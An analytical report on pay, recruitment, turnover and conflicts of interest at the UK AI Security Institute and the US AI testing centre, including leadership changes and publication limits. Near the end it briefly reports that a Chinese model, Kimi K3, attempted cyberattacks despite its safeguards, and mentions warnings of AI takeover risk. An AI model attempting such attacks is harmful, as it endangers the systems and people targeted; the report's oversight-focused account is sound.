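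Irving enjoyed his colleagues, who included civil servants, lawyers and policy experts as well as machine-learning researchers. When he arrived, he found the institute slightly less bureaucratic than DeepMind, mainly because it was small. But a senior researcher would find fewer peers there than at a large company. Irving said it is much easier for the institute to hire talented junior people than experienced ones, and that the juniors could sometimes use more experienced advice.

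In 2023, recruits worried about their standing in the field because nobody knew whether a government laboratory would produce anything worth reading. That is less of a worry now. When Irving's new organisation introduces him to readers and donors, it lists his post at the institute before those at DeepMind and OpenAI. Leung went on to advise a prime minister. Both had good reputations before they joined, so their careers are weaker evidence of how working at the institute affects someone less established.

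### Why they left

The Cabinet Office announced in September 2026 that Leung would give up her full-time posts "due to personal circumstances", a phrase that could cover almost anything. That summer, a new prime minister had abolished the science department, Ilott had taken charge of a new AI Taskforce, and the institute had gained two new directors. Nothing published connects these changes to her decision. She took on part-time posts in government alongside her fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution, a policy research centre. Her continued work for the government is more consistent with the official explanation than with a quarrel.

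Irving said he was leaving London because moving back to the United States was better for his partner, and that the Bay Area and London were the only two places where he could do his work. He called the institute his favourite job to date and wrote that friction with the rest of government had in many ways fallen, because successful teams earned more freedom. Some of this praise may be tact, since he was staying on as an adviser and used the same post to look for his successor.

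Irving's new non-profit, Resolution, offered him a chance to put far more money into the subject he cared about most, alignment, which means making AI systems behave as intended. It focuses mostly on mathematical theory that its founders think companies neglect. They want to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, much of it to pay for AI models that carry out research. Even the lower figure is more than the institute's yearly budget of about £66 million, which also has to pay for testing and policy work. Family reasons do not explain why Irving started a new organisation. The institute had announced its San Francisco office two years earlier, though he has not said whether he could have worked from there.

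Resolution's founders also say they did not join a company because they may find that alignment is much harder than the industry hopes, and "it is easier to be loud from the outside." The same could apply to leaving government. In the June interview Irving said the right time to slow down AI development was now, or some time in the past, and a serving official might have hesitated to say so. But the institute's two directors starkly warned the prime minister in their letter that November, so officials there could evidently be blunt in writing.

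Irving left with colleagues from the institute's alignment team, which had run a £30 million programme of research grants. Resolution's founding team includes Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from that team, and more of its researchers were joining them. An institution that recruits people by offering them the chance to work with a particular scientist can lose several of them when that scientist leaves.

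### How long people stay

The institute's progress reports include the number of arrivals but no turnover rate, so the evidence on retention is limited to a few named people. David Krueger, the Cambridge academic who helped set up the research programme, returned to academia and advocacy after six months. Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on AI's social harms whom Hogarth announced as a research director in October 2023, had agreed to give up that role by early February. Hogarth said this was partly so she could continue her other projects.

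The institute's leaders stayed longer, but few kept the same job. Ilott was promoted within the department in 2025, and Adam Beaumont, formerly head of AI at GCHQ, replaced him as interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Beaumont's term ended in August 2026. By the end of September, the people who had been director, chief scientist and chief technology officer two years earlier had all left those posts.

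Some staff described their time at the institute to the New York Times as a "tour of duty", and two or three years is a reasonable length for one. Regular turnover has an advantage because inside knowledge of the field dates quickly, but it becomes a problem if no one replaces the experts who leave. Irving's plea for someone to "come and do my job" suggests that he did not expect many candidates.

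### Whether mission can replace pay

Appeals to mission seem to work best on people early in their careers. They have less unvested equity to lose, and the institute can give them responsibility sooner than a large company would, as it did with Xander Davies, who leads its red team. Irving told younger researchers that few places offered a better combination of public service, advanced research and good mentors.

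The institute recruited senior people who already shared its aims. While still at GovAI, Leung described her subject in the Future of Life Institute's *Jade Leung* as one of the most important challenges of the century. Irving had spent years leading safety teams. OpenAI had employed both of them to work on the dangers of AI, so they could have pursued a similar mission on a company salary. The institute also offered independence from the companies and a place close to government.

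Irving thinks many more company safety researchers should make this move because of diminishing returns. Companies already have a lot of safety researchers, so colleagues would partly make up for one who left, while a government with few experts would gain a great deal. He thinks researchers resist this conclusion because each sees their own project as irreplaceable. Some may be right, since Irving accepts that certain research needs a company's models and computers. He says the argument also applies to non-profits, and Resolution is now looking for experienced researchers too. Its founders acknowledge that they may add to the shortage. The institute therefore has to compete with companies on pay and with organisations like Resolution on mission.

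A more serious objection is that people who take a large pay cut to work on AI risk will mostly be those alarmed by it. Leung and Irving fit that description. Leung's old group began at the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival. Irving expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within two or three years. Reed, who interviewed him, had worked at the institute and then at GovAI. Chowdhury's early departure doesn't clearly add to the evidence of a narrow outlook, since Krueger, who worried about catastrophic risks, left at about the same time. The UK institute also hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its work on AI's effects on society.

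Irving recalls arguing in about 2018 with Dario Amodei, then a colleague at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic, about whether good behaviour in a trained model would carry over as the model grew more powerful. Amodei expected it would, but Irving doubted it and still does. The answer affects how far testers should trust reassuring results from today's models. Irving also thinks that company safety teams suffer from groupthink of their own, so hiring from them would not necessarily bring in a wider range of opinion.

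The real danger is that staff's fears about AI could affect their findings. TIME reported that the institute found no significant new risks when it tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its release. This is slight evidence against such bias, since an alarmist would have wanted a different result. But it is only one test, and outsiders can't check the overall pattern while so many results stay private. Better pay would help by attracting capable researchers who are not especially worried about AI and so have little reason to accept less money.

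## The 2026 search for a UK director, and how the pay compared with company pay

In June 2026, when Geoffrey Irving was leaving and an interim director was in charge, the UK institute advertised its two top jobs. The director would earn between £100,000 and £162,500 a year. The chief research officer, an equal partner in running the institute, would earn between £230,000 and £240,000. The top of the director's range was £67,500 below the bottom of the chief research officer's.

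### Two leaders on different terms

The director and the chief research officer would together lead about 200 staff, according to *Director AISI*, the AI Security Institute's advertisement for the director's job. That is roughly twice the number the New York Times had counted a month earlier. The director is in charge of policy, national security and operations, which includes advising ministers, setting the UK's aims in international talks and keeping developers cooperative. The chief research officer decides the scientific direction. Both are responsible for the institute's strategy and reputation, and neither reports to the other.

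The second advertisement, the AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer*, offered very different terms.

| | Director | Chief research officer |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | £100,000–£162,500 | £230,000–£240,000 |
| Employer's yearly pension contribution (28.97%) at the lowest salary | £28,970 | £66,631 |
| Expected stay | Three years | One year |
| Knowledge of AI | A strong understanding, or proof of being able to acquire expertise rapidly | A significant body of original frontier AI research |
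| Nationality | Standard civil service rules | Other nationalities possible by a separate route |

The institute would let a new director learn about AI after starting, but it was much less flexible about leadership experience. It wanted a proven record of running a complex, high-profile organisation and of advising ministers or people of similar rank.

These terms suggest that the government did not expect to find one person who could run a public body, handle ministers and judge frontier research, at least for a civil service director's salary. It created a separate job for the scarcest skill, judging research, and paid extra only for that job. It also expected the scientist to stay only a third as long. Neither length of stay is binding, because the department describes it as an expectation outside the contract, but a candidate who hopes to return to a company soon will notice the difference.

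A more ordinary explanation for the split is that two hundred staff is plenty for two people to manage, and the institute already had a director and a chief scientist. But the new scientist would have the same rank as the director. That costs the Treasury nothing and may matter a good deal to someone who has led a team at DeepMind and does not want to report to a civil servant.

The drawback is that nobody clearly has final authority. Suppose the chief research officer wants to publish a finding that a company disputes, and the director fears that the company will withhold its next model. Both could claim the right to decide, because both job descriptions include dealing with frontier companies. A minister or senior official would have to settle it, which would give politicians a way to influence a scientific question.

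The nationality rules also made the director's job hard to fill from California. It was open to British and Irish citizens, Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in the UK, and several groups with European or Turkish connections, so most Americans could not apply. The director also needed Security Check vetting, which usually requires at least two years of recent UK residence, according to the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. For the chief research officer, the department was willing to look for a way around the nationality rules and to sponsor a visa, though it warned that this could delay the start.

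Neither advertisement mentions shares in AI companies, although both came with longer information packs for candidates. Anyone applying from a frontier company would care more about what happens to their shares than about most of the benefits on offer, which include retail discounts and an extra day of leave for each year of service.

### From Ilott to Beaumont to de Zoete

No director of the UK institute has come from a frontier company. Oliver Ilott, the first, was a researcher at the Institute for Government, a think tank, before joining the civil service. He worked on Brexit from 2017 to 2020 and then led the strategy team of the Cabinet Office's Covid taskforce, according to his official biography, *Ollie Ilott*. After that he ran the domestic affairs team in the prime minister's private office. He knew how to get decisions from Downing Street, which was a useful skill for building a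 new organisation quickly.

Adam Beaumont, who took over from Ilott as interim director in the autumn of 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ. His official biography, *Adam Beaumont*, says he also ran an AI research lab and provided crisis leadership during major terrorist incidents. That makes him the most technical of the three directors, though his experience was in intelligence and he had worked in government since at least 2007. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, interpreted his appointment as a further move away from safety and towards security. The institute's change of name earlier that year had also suggested this shift. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026.

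His successor, Henry de Zoete, came from politics and business. He advised Michael Gove at the Department for Education from 2010 to 2013 and was digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union. He also founded Look After My Bills, which helped households save money on their bills. As Rishi Sunak's AI adviser until July 2024, he led the work on the Bletchley Park summit and on setting up the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*.

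De Zoete had returned to government only a few months earlier, in March 2026, when the Labour government made him a part-time adviser on AI and investment to attract foreign money to British technology. Trendall (2026), in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, asked the department about his salary and hours, and whether it had advertised the job. The department did not supply those details, but said the appointment had complied with the civil service's recruitment rules. The director's job, by contrast, was openly advertised. Ilott, by then the director general responsible for the institute, held information sessions for possible applicants to both posts.

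The directors have all known government well, and two had worked for a prime minister. Their backgrounds fit the advertisement and suggest that the salary is less of an obstacle than it first looks, because the people who take this job are not giving up shares in a frontier company. For a rising civil servant, £100,000 or more may well be a pay rise. De Zoete has sold a company, so he can probably afford, like Ian Hogarth, to care less about the salary.

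Like Hogarth, de Zoete has investments that could create a conflict of interest. In March he described himself as an investor in more than a hundred start-ups, over twice the number reported for Hogarth in 2023. Some could be AI companies or sell to them. UKTN reported his appointment in August without mentioning those investments. A director has more control over tests and agreements than a part-time chair does, so the case for a public list of relevant holdings is at least as strong as it was for Hogarth.

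### Who leads the research

It is unclear whether anyone got the better-paid job. The August announcement covered a director and a chief strategy officer, but not a chief research officer.

Nate Burnikell's government biography, *Nate Burnikell*, gives his official title as chief strategy officer. When the institute published the November letter to the prime minister, it called de Zoete and Burnikell its "Directors". Burnikell may have become a co-director during the autumn, but the institute was more likely using the word loosely for the two people in charge.

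He is a career civil servant who entered government through an internship for students from poorer backgrounds. He worked on Covid, supply chains and the scheme that housed Ukrainian refugees, then became head of safety at the original taskforce. Just before his promotion he was deputy director of the institute's research unit, where he set research strategy and led the technical teams, so he knows the institute's science well as a manager. The advertisement required a chief research officer to have done research of their own, and his biography lists none.

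In October, after Irving and Jade Leung had both given up their full-time posts, the AI Security Institute was still inviting people to express interest in becoming research directors. The chief research officer job was most likely still empty in late November, because the institute had not announced an appointment and the job includes representing it in public. The institute could still have made an unannounced appointment, or have been waiting for someone to serve out a notice period. If the job was empty, a salary of £230,000 had not been enough to fill it within six months.

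### What the institute pays its researchers

The AI Security Institute has its own pay bands for technical staff below the top jobs, listed in its September 2026 advertisement *Misuse Red Team*. Each salary combines a base with a "technical allowance" that lets the institute pay more than normal civil service rates. The allowance is paid monthly with the base, but the employer pays pension contributions only on the base. The last column below shows the employer's contribution, at 28.97% of each base.

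| Level | Total salary | Base | Technical allowance | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | about £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | about £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | about £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | about £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | about £21,600 |

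The pension is therefore worth less to a senior researcher than the advertised rate suggests. At Level 7 the employer pays in about 15% of total salary. The director and the chief research officer get the full 28.97% on everything they earn.

A researcher at Level 5 has a higher salary than a director who starts at £100,000. Adding the pension puts the director slightly ahead of someone at the bottom of Level 5, but well behind anyone at Level 6. Level 6 includes the heads of research teams on subjects such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The AI Security Institute's *Workstream Lead* offered £125,000 to £135,000 for those jobs in August 2026. New entrants were expected to start at the minimum, so someone arriving from a company would probably get £125,000.

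Other parts of the British state pay similar amounts for senior AI jobs. The Ministry of Defence advertised for a chief AI officer in March 2026 at up to £185,000, according to City AM's *MoD looks to hire AI chief on £185,000*. That maximum falls between the institute's two leadership salaries. The offer to the chief research officer was generous by public-sector standards.

### What companies pay

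In May 2026 OpenAI was looking for a safety researcher to prepare for AI systems that can design and train better versions of themselves. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* reported that it offered $295,000 to $445,000, or £233,000 to £352,000 at the article's exchange rate. The work involved defending models against poisoned training data and finding ways to interpret their reasoning. It was a research job, with no mention of running an organisation, and the bottom of its pay range was slightly above the minimum for the UK's chief research officer.

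The article does not say whether the range includes equity. It very probably does not, because the salary range that Californian law requires employers to advertise excludes equity. IBTimes UK mentions no bonus.

Scale AI, which supplies training data and testing services to AI developers, has advertised a job closer to the director's, *Head of Policy & Security Research Lab*. The role involves managing researchers, running recruitment and working directly with government safety institutes. The advertised base salary is $198,000 to $247,000, or roughly £156,000 to £195,000 at the same exchange rate. The package also includes an unstated amount of equity, subject to board approval, and lists no annual bonus. Scale is not a frontier company, so its shares may be worth much less than OpenAI's. On salary alone, a well-paid UK director would earn about as much as someone at the bottom of Scale's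 range.

These salaries are higher than the government's, but by far less than the ten-to-one ratio that Hogarth described to peers in 2023. Most of the remaining difference is equity. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. A few very large awards pull up an average like that, so a typical researcher probably received less. Still, the figure makes it plausible that experienced people could earn, over several years, the "multimillion-dollar packages" that some of the institute's staff reportedly gave up.

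Headline figures are larger still. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He was talking about a rival that was trying to poach his employees, and only a few people can have had offers that large. The offers matter here because those few people would make excellent chief research officers. For everyone else, the advertised ranges are a better guide to salary, though equity remains a large unknown.

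### How vesting holds people

Companies usually hand over equity gradually, often over four years, and give none until the employee has stayed for a minimum period. At Anthropic that period was six months in 2026, according to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned that September after four months. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon had become alarmed about the pace of AI development and left two months before any of his shares would have vested.

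The size of Coxon's award is not public, but a hypothetical one shows how much someone can gain by waiting. Suppose a company promises a researcher £1.2 million in shares over four years, and she receives the first six months' worth all at once at the end of the sixth month. She would get no shares if she left after four months. Staying two more months would get her £150,000 in shares, or £75,000 for each extra month, on top of her salary. After that she would earn £25,000 in shares every month.

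After a year this researcher owns £300,000 of shares and would still lose £900,000 by leaving. If the company's value then doubles, she would lose £1.8 million. Many companies also make new awards about once a year, so staff always have more shares to wait for. OpenAI staff had another reason to stay in 2026. Investors had valued the company at $852 billion in March, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which would make it much easier for staff to turn their holdings into cash.

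Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares anyway. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", and his resignation post drew more than 115 million views. His warning was easier to believe because he had no financial interest. Mills contrasted him with researchers at Google and elsewhere who had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with their shares already vested. Vesting could explain that timing, but so could people taking years to become disillusioned.

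He did still hold equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. If the UK institute had hired him that month, he could have judged Anthropic's models without a stake in the company, but he would have had to sell his OpenAI shares or stay away from OpenAI's models. People in this field change employers often, so officials need to ask about every employer a candidate has had.

Being flexible about start dates is an almost free way for a recruiter to help with vesting. Letting a candidate start eight weeks later may save her more than a year's government salary. But this only works for the next vesting payment, and the government cannot wait four years for a director.

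### Three years in government

To illustrate what the institute asks a company researcher to give up, suppose a safety researcher at OpenAI earns $370,000, the middle of the advertised range, or about £292,500 at IBTimes UK's exchange rate. She also has unvested shares worth £1 million today, which would become hers over the next three years. The £1 million is an assumption, set well below what the company's reported average would imply.

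The calculation also assumes that she stays in government for three years, both salaries stay the same, she would get no bonus or new shares at OpenAI, and its shares keep their present value. It ignores tax, moving costs and any pension contribution from OpenAI. It takes the difference in salary over three years, adds the value of the shares she loses and subtracts what the British government pays into her pension. Amounts are in thousands of pounds.

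| Government job and salary | Salary lost | Shares lost | Pension gained | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director at £100,000 | 578 | 1,000 | 87 | 1,491 |
| Level 7 researcher at £145,000 | 443 | 1,000 | 65 | 1,378 |
| Director at £162,500 | 390 | 1,000 | 141 | 1,249 |
| Chief research officer at £230,000 | 188 | 1,000 | 200 | 988 |

The salary offered to the chief research officer is nearly competitive with company salaries. Over three years, the pension contributions slightly exceed the cut in salary, so almost all of the loss is equity. A director on £100,000 loses nearly £600,000 in salary as well as the equity.

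The results depend heavily on the value of the shares. She would lose about £3.5 million by becoming chief research officer if she were due OpenAI's reported average of $1.5 million a year, but she might lose nothing if the company's shares collapsed. AI-related shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, and a cautious person could reasonably prefer a guaranteed salary to a large holding in one company. The exchange rate matters much less, since at $1.35 to the pound every loss in the table would shrink by about £55,000.

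The pension figures probably make the government's offer look better than it is. They measure what the employer pays in, but the pension's value to her depends on her age and how long she lives. She also has to contribute, and someone on £230,000 may face an extra tax charge for building up so much pension in a year. The scheme also has a kind of vesting. Under its normal rules, a member who leaves within two years cannot keep a pension in it, and must either take a refund of her own contributions or transfer what she has built up to another scheme. This would apply to a chief research officer who stayed for only the expected year.

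With the £1 million of shares, the government would have to pay her about £485,000 a year to leave her no worse off, counting the larger pension contributions that a higher salary would bring. That is more than double what it offered and a very high salary for a civil servant. Later sections consider other ways to raise the money. Few recruits would insist on full compensation, since people like Irving and Leung accepted large pay cuts for the sake of the work. But larger cuts rule out more candidates, starting with those who have children, debts or only a moderate interest in public service.

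### Better leaders or worse motives

Some people think a large pay cut is a useful test, because anyone who accepts one probably cares about the job, while a government that offered £485,000 might attract people who mainly want the money. This is a real worry for a body whose leaders have to resist pressure from rich companies. But low pay also favours people who are already wealthy, and wealth in this field often comes from investing in technology. Others may accept low pay because they expect to earn the money back later, which is a reason to doubt their independence.

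The best-known experiment on this question took place in Mexico in 2011, when the federal government was hiring about 350 community development agents to work in some of the country's poorest municipalities. Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi (2013) reported the results in *Strengthening State Capabilities*. The programme recruited at 106 sites and chose at random whether each would advertise the job at 5,000 or 3,750 pesos a month. Applicants sat an exam that measured their intelligence, personality and motivation for public service. The programme then offered jobs to randomly chosen suitable applicants, so that the researchers could also see how the wage affected acceptance.

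The higher wage attracted applicants who scored higher on the intelligence test and had earned more in their previous jobs. They were also, if anything, more inclined towards public service, so the researchers found no sign that it had attracted people with worse motives. About 43% of those offered a job at the lower wage took it, and the higher wage raised that share by about 15 percentage points. The researchers estimated that raising the wage by 1% would bring in about 2% more workers.

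Random assignment makes this experiment much stronger evidence than a comparison of well-paid and badly paid agencies, which differ in many other ways. But the jobs it studied were very different. Even the lower wage was more than most people in those municipalities earned, so the experiment compared good pay with better pay. The UK institute, by contrast, offers company researchers less than they already earn. Raising the director's pay by a third, the increase tested in Mexico, would bring the top of the range to about £217,000, still less than the government was offering the chief research officer.

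The candidate pools also differ in size. An estimate of how many more people apply is useful when hiring 350 agents, but perhaps a few dozen people in the world could do the chief research officer's job well, and whether one of them accepts may depend on a partner's career or a vesting date. The Mexican study also measured motivation with a questionnaire before recruits started work, and did not test how they behaved years later when someone with money wanted a favour.

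*Financial Incentives as Signals* (Erika Deserranno, 2019) provides evidence on the other side, from a non-profit in Uganda that was recruiting village promoters, a new job there. Telling people that the job paid more attracted more applicants but put off some of the most socially motivated, who took the high pay as a sign that the work did less for the community. Recruits with stronger social motives stayed longer and performed better. This deterrent effect is most plausible when people know little about a job. AI researchers already know what the UK institute does, and few would conclude from a higher salary that it had stopped caring about safety.

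The Mexican result probably applies best to the institute's ordinary researchers, because there are more of them and the pay gap is easier to close for people who have not yet built up much equity. Raising Level 4 or Level 5 salaries by a third would very likely bring in more good applicants, and there is little reason to fear that they would care less about the work. For the chief research officer, the experiment gives some reassurance that a higher offer need not attract the wrong person, but it doesn't show much about how large an offer would be enough. The government could learn something about that from its 2026 search by publishing how many qualified people applied for each of the two jobs, how many came from frontier companies, and how many turned down an offer because of the pay.

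## How the US centre's leaders were chosen and removed, 2024 to 2026

Two months before Britain advertised for a chief research officer, the US Department of Commerce picked Collin Burns, a researcher from Anthropic, to direct the US centre. He was out within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Since July 2026 Arvind Raman has run the centre on top of his main job as head of its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's scientific body for measurement.

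### The first leaders

Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, named Elizabeth Kelly the centre's first director in February 2024. Kelly came from the White House, where she had advised Biden on economic policy. An administration official told TIME that she had helped develop his executive order on AI from the beginning.

Two months later Raimondo expanded the team, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Paul Christiano became head of AI safety. At OpenAI he had helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and made ChatGPT possible.

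The US centre divided the work much as the UK institute in London did, between a director who knew government and a scientist who had worked at a frontier company. Christiano had left OpenAI about three years earlier, so his inside knowledge was older than Jade Leung's or Geoffrey Irving's when they joined the UK institute, and his ties to his former employer were probably looser.

In March 2024, before his appointment was official, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over it. They reportedly feared that his links to effective altruism and longtermism (a view that gives great weight to the distant future) would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source alleged that officials had rushed him through the hiring process without telling anyone.

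The evidence for a revolt was thin. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources with "direct knowledge of the situation". It did not identify them as NIST employees, name anyone who objected or estimate how many people had objected. A month later, Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* still described the staff's opposition as a rumour.

Even so, NIST scientists could plausibly have had this worry. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, told VentureBeat that he understood it because NIST, known for well-grounded measurement, now had to evaluate hypothetical risks from general-purpose models. He also thought Christiano "extremely qualified" for the institute's work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, but hoped Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if it drove out NIST's best scientists.

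Officials replied in general terms about competence. The statement announcing the new team called its members "the best in their fields", but the reported complaint was about Christiano's beliefs, which no rule on shares or recusal could have addressed. He kept the job until 2026, under two presidents with very different views on AI. In June 2026 Ted Budd, a Republican senator, described NIST's AI experts as a trusted resource for leading American developers (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The appointment does not seem to have ruined the agency's reputation for sound measurement, as some of its staff feared in 2024 that it would.

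### What the government could pay

US law limits federal salaries more rigidly than British rules do. In 2026 a senior scientist on the ordinary federal scale could earn at most about $197,000 a year, including the supplement for working in an expensive city. NIST has its own pay bands, but they have the same ceiling.

The director's post probably belongs to the Senior Executive Service, the corps of top federal managers. Its maximum salary was about $228,000 in departments with an approved performance appraisal system and about $210,000 elsewhere. A few special posts for senior scientists have the same limits. Agencies can add a recruitment bonus, but a separate cap on total yearly pay limits how much it can help.

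At the exchange rate used for the British comparison, the UK institute offered its director up to about $206,000 and its chief research officer at least $291,000. The US centre could therefore pay a director slightly more than the UK institute could, but a top scientist much less. The midpoint of OpenAI's advertised pay range for a safety researcher, $370,000, was $142,000 above the highest of these federal ceilings. As in Britain, that gap would be small compared with the unvested equity many candidates would lose.

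### Where Kelly and Christiano went next

Kelly left on 5 February 2025, about two weeks after President Trump took office. During her year in charge, the institute agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release (Insurance Journal, 2025). She is now head of beneficial deployments at Anthropic, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*.

Her move is a clear case of the revolving door, although she had come to the institute from the White House. The institute she ran had made the government's first testing agreement with Anthropic. No one has shown that the prospect of a job there influenced her, and OpenAI signed an agreement too. Her job at Anthropic is about using AI for public benefit rather than testing models. US law allows such moves but restricts former officials' dealings with the government on matters they handled.

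Soon after Kelly left, the remaining staff were at risk of losing their jobs. Fortune (2025) reported that expected layoffs of federal workers still on probation, usually the first year of employment, could end the institute because most of its staff were recent hires. Their probationary status meant that people who had just given up a company salary to join were among the easiest to dismiss.

The institute got a new name and purpose but continued to test models. When the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the new name in June 2025, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

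Christiano's next move was more unusual because he did not entirely leave the US centre. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI's business, announced in September 2026 that he was joining its board. He also joined the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI, and became a non-voting observer on the board of the business. In November, BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) still listed him as a senior technical adviser at the US centre. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes his main job as leading the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit he founded.

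He therefore advises the centre while helping to govern one of the companies it tests. This is a conflict of interest even if OpenAI pays him nothing, because he has duties to both OpenAI's foundation and the public. Recusing himself from the centre's work on OpenAI's models would resolve most of the conflict, but it is unclear whether he has agreed to do so. He doesn't seem to be protecting OpenAI's commercial interests in public. In the same month, he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and he thinks developers should probably slow down now.

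### Four days in April 2026

The Department of Commerce chose Burns about fourteen months after Kelly left. He had been a researcher at OpenAI and, most recently, at Anthropic. At OpenAI he studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one, a question close to the centre's work. Few people with such recent experience of frontier models apply for government jobs.

The Washington Post published the most detailed account of Burns's removal on 24 April, citing anonymous sources who described private conversations. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) repeated its main points the next day. According to the Post, he started work on Monday 20 April. Little is public about what he did on Tuesday and Wednesday.

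On Thursday afternoon he was asked to resign. The Post's sources said the White House had pushed him out and that officials were concerned about his past work at Anthropic. One source added that some senior White House figures had not known about his selection in advance.

The department gave a milder account that day. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department had selected Fall while Burns was still "in the onboarding process". A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said it had decided to go in a different direction. The Daily Signal, which published the article, later removed a statement that Burns would leave the centre and added a note about the change.

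These accounts conflict less than they appear to. New federal employees usually spend their first days on paperwork, security and ethics forms, so Burns could have been on the payroll and still "onboarding" on Thursday. The request that he resign suggests that he already held a post. Later reports mostly follow the Post. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) describes a director "hired and then fired within days". Burns had probably started work but not finished the formalities.

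The accounts also differ on who made the decision. Mitchell's sources attributed it to the Commerce Department, while the Post's attributed it to the White House. Both could be formally true, since the department would have had to carry out a White House decision. But the department had just chosen Burns itself, and it seems unlikely to have changed its mind within four days unless someone more powerful intervened.

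Fall's appointment was announced the same Thursday, and MeriTalk reported that he joined the centre about a week later. Someone had evidently approached him before Burns resigned, or agreed terms with him very quickly. The government had a replacement ready within hours for a post that is supposed to be hard to fill. It did this by choosing someone with a different background. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and spent much of his career in government research.

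### The quarrel with Anthropic

Anthropic, Burns's former employer, had been fighting the administration for months. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) traces the dispute to talks early that year about how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's AI in classified settings. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic insisted on certain restrictions on military use, and the talks broke down.

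Defence secretary Pete Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries. Lawsuits followed, and the White House considered an executive order against the company. According to Fortune (2026), Trump and Hegseth were trying to damage Anthropic's business in retaliation.

Yet parts of the government wanted Anthropic's models. In the week of Burns's removal, Mitchell noted a report that the National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that Anthropic had restricted it to about 40 organisations. The centre was the government's main link to AI companies and would have to assess such models. Someone who had recently worked at Anthropic could have been very useful to the centre, but some officials were least likely to trust such a person.

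Few details are known about what Burns gave up for the job. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country, only to be "rewarded by his country with a punch in the face". Ball did not give an amount or explain how Burns gave up the stock. Burns may have lost unvested shares by resigning, sold vested ones to comply with the federal conflict-of-interest law, or both.

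The difference matters to the next candidate because someone who sells vested shares at least keeps the money. Anthropic had recently raised money at a $380 billion valuation, according to Fortune, so even a 0.001 per cent stake was worth $3.8 million. Burns might also have kept shares from his time at OpenAI, but published sources don't establish whether he did.

### Fall's three months

Testing appeared to expand at the start of Fall's tenure. On 5 May the department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release. It had also renegotiated the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Fall had been in the job for only a few days, so others must have done most of the negotiating. Later that month the department removed the details of the three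 new agreements from its website without explanation, Transformer reported.

In June the centre lost much of its public role. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order directing the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The order also set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. Some officials thought the order gave a new group the work the centre was already doing.

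A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while it implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. His office later asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute.

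There were security reasons for caution, since a detailed report on how testers made a model write an attack could help someone repeat it. The UK institute often keeps its results private too. But a general ban on publishing withholds more than the dangerous details. Budd asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, to let the centre publish as much as possible, arguing that its reports helped other researchers and warned businesses about weaknesses in Chinese models.

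The ban was not complete. In July the centre and the UK institute published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China's Communist Party, cited the assessment in a letter to Lutnick the following month. Khanna (2026) complained that the centre had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under Trump's own AI plan, the centre was supposed to study both and publish "as appropriate". Outsiders do, however, now see much less of the centre's work on American models.

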